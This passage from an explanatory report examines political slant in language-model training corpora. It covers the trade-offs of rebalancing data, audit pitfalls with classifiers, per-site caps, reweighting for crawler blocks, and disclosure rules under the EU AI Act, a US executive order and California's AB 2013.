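The conflict shrinks somewhat if the builder judges individual documents instead of outlets and checks only their factual claims. A fact-checker can test a columnist's claim that rents rose by a third, but not the view that a tenant's security matters more than a landlord's return. A builder could apply the same accuracy test to both sides and then balance the documents that pass. In the example, though, 5,000 left-leaning documents and 2,000 right-leaning ones pass. Even with better measurement, the builder would have to discard 3,000 accurate left-leaning documents, use each right-leaning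 one two and a half times on average, or accept 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

### The cost of a correction

Nobody seems to have tested how a political correction affects both the balance of a corpus and the benchmark scores of a model trained on it. Scores would probably fall only slightly, because so little text is partisan. In Dolma 3, a builder could equalise the numbers of documents labelled left and right by dropping about 1.7% of all documents. Fan and colleagues removed more than that when they took out news publishers, and general-knowledge scores hardly changed.

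Equalising the labels doesn't necessarily equalise the text. Suppose that a corpus has 2,000 left-leaning documents and 1,000 right-leaning ones, and that the classifier finds 59% of the left-leaning documents and 75% of the right-leaning ones, as it does on news articles. It labels 1,180 documents left and 750 right. The builder drops 430 of the left-labelled documents, which leaves 750 labels on each side. But the corpus still has 1,570 left-leaning documents, or 1.57 for each right-leaning one. An auditor using the same classifier would report that the corpus is balanced, so the check has to use human readers or a classifier that played no part in the correction.

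Correcting the overall ratio can also create new skews on individual issues. Overall, RefinedWeb has 2.27 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, but the ratio of left to right positions is 3.9 on environmental protection and 1.2 on limits to migration. If a builder deleted left-leaning documents at random until the overall ratio reached 1.0, and this removed the same share of documents with left positions on each issue, the ratio would drop to 1.7 on the environment and 0.5 on migration. Sampling separately for each policy avoids this, but many policies have too few documents to sample from, and repeating those documents makes a model more likely to memorise them.

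### Tools that don't need slant labels

Topic quotas are the best-tested tool, since Wettig and colleagues used quotas for topics and formats to raise average benchmark scores by three points. They chose their quotas to improve those scores, so a mix chosen for political reasons might raise them less. Quotas also don't correct slant within a topic.

A cap on documents per site stops a few large outlets from dominating, but it also favors anyone who spreads text over many sites. With a cap of 1,000, a newspaper with 50,000 articles would lose 98% of them, while a network of 450 imitation local papers with 900 pages each would keep all 405,000. Capping by owner would prevent this, if the builder can find out who owns each site.

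Weighting documents by their number of copies, which improved FineWeb2's benchmark scores, would mostly restore news agency reports, and with them some politically centrist text. It would also give more weight to releases from any press office that many sites reprint.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sampling to make up for text missing from outlets that block crawlers, though they didn't test this. The usual method is to weight each remaining outlet by one over the share of its group that is still open. Their blocking figures for OpenAI's crawler give weights of 2.4 for neutral outlets, 1.2 for left-leaning ones and 1.0 for right-leaning ones. The method respects the blocks, but it assumes that open neutral outlets publish text similar to that of the blocked ones. Larger sites block more often, so a small-town paper might have to represent the *New York Times*.

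A builder can also change a quality classifier's reference text. If the crawl leans left, a reference text with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning writing would tend to favour right-leaning pages. That helps a builder who wants to give both sides equal weight, but works against one who wants to keep the crawl's political balance. Changing the reference text can also hurt performance, as Nait Saada and colleagues found with mathematical pages.

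Correcting the model instead of the corpus may be cheaper than any of these. Rozado measured only a mild left lean in six base models and a stronger one in most of 20 conversational models. He also notes that fine-tuning on politically skewed text can move a model left or right at fairly low cost. But fine-tuning can't restore facts and arguments that a filter removed from the training data.

Publishing a record of what each filter removed would help people whichever target they favor, though it would not change the balance of the data. Because Common Crawl is public, the record could list each removed page's address, the step that removed it and its score, without hosting spam or copyrighted articles. For the 252.6 billion documents behind Dolma 3, a full list would take about 38 terabytes at 150 bytes per entry. A random sample of one in a thousand would take about 38 gigabytes and still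 cover about 250 million pages. The main drawback is that spammers could study the list to learn what gets through.

### What outsiders can learn about closed corpora

Measuring relative survival requires both the input and the output of a filter, and companies that keep their corpora secret publish neither. Outsiders can still learn something about the input. Site owners can see a company's crawler in their server logs. Memorisation tests, like the one Waight and colleagues ran on Chinese state media, can reveal text that appeared many times in a model's training data, but they reveal little about text that appeared once.

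Company documents are mostly general. Anthropic says its crawler follows robots.txt and stays out of password-protected pages, but according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's privacy documentation doesn't identify the sources used for Claude 4. Leaks are more specific but easy to misread. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the contractor Surge AI, that listed sites for workers to use or avoid. The workers were helping to fine-tune Claude, so the list isn't evidence of which outlets were in the pretraining corpus.

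### The EU's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Its most useful item for a political audit is a list of the sites that the provider's own crawlers scraped. The list must include the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Because a few sites supply most web text, this list should cover most of what a company scraped. An auditor could match it to outlet ratings and count the left- and right-leaning outlets, but couldn't weight them by amount of text, because providers don't have to report that figure for each site.

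The rest of the form asks for less.

| Source of text | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Own crawling | Crawler names, dates, types of site, top domains |
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl | Names of the large ones, no domains |
| Licensed text | That licences exist, and for which kind of content |
| Total amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |

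A company that relied on Common Crawl alone could therefore comply without naming any newspapers. The European Commission doesn't require providers to disclose their exact mix of sources, and it treats the precise way they curate data as a trade secret. On the form, providers describe their general approach to selecting part of a large public dataset and their measures against illegal content, but not what a quality filter removed. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the broad size bands; the group had proposed precise figures for size and composition. Even the scope of the domain list has caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

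The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Compliance was slow at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could assess only five documents in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. No official registry exists, so researchers have to search for each summary.

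The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. It first used these powers later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that hadn't published the form.

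By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a site run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, in that order. The open Swiss model Apertus gets an A and an A+, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. The grades reflect how clearly and fully a provider fills in the form, so a high grade doesn't mean the corpus is balanced.

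The public summaries give little of the detail an auditor most needs. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't say which snapshots they used, so nobody could look up which outlets those snapshots included or which had already blocked the crawler when they were taken.

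### US rules

American federal policy sets a standard for models' answers but few requirements for their training data. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models must be truthful when people ask for facts and that they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the contract's terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

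The order sets no target for the political make-up of a corpus and does not require vendors to list their sources. Vendors can show that they comply by providing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain basic documentation, such as model, system or data cards, and allowed them to ask for more information about how a vendor trained its model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

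The order's rule on intentional judgements would seem not to cover most of the tilts that researchers have found or suspected in curation, because they are side effects. But a vendor that resampled its corpus by slant would be making a deliberate political choice, even if its purpose was balance, and would be wise to document it. The order also combines truthfulness with neutrality, much as Rozado had proposed six months earlier, so it has the same conflict between them wherever accurate text leans to one side.

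California's training-data law, AB 2013, addresses curation more directly. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A general sentence about removing low-quality pages might satisfy this requirement, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whose pages were removed.
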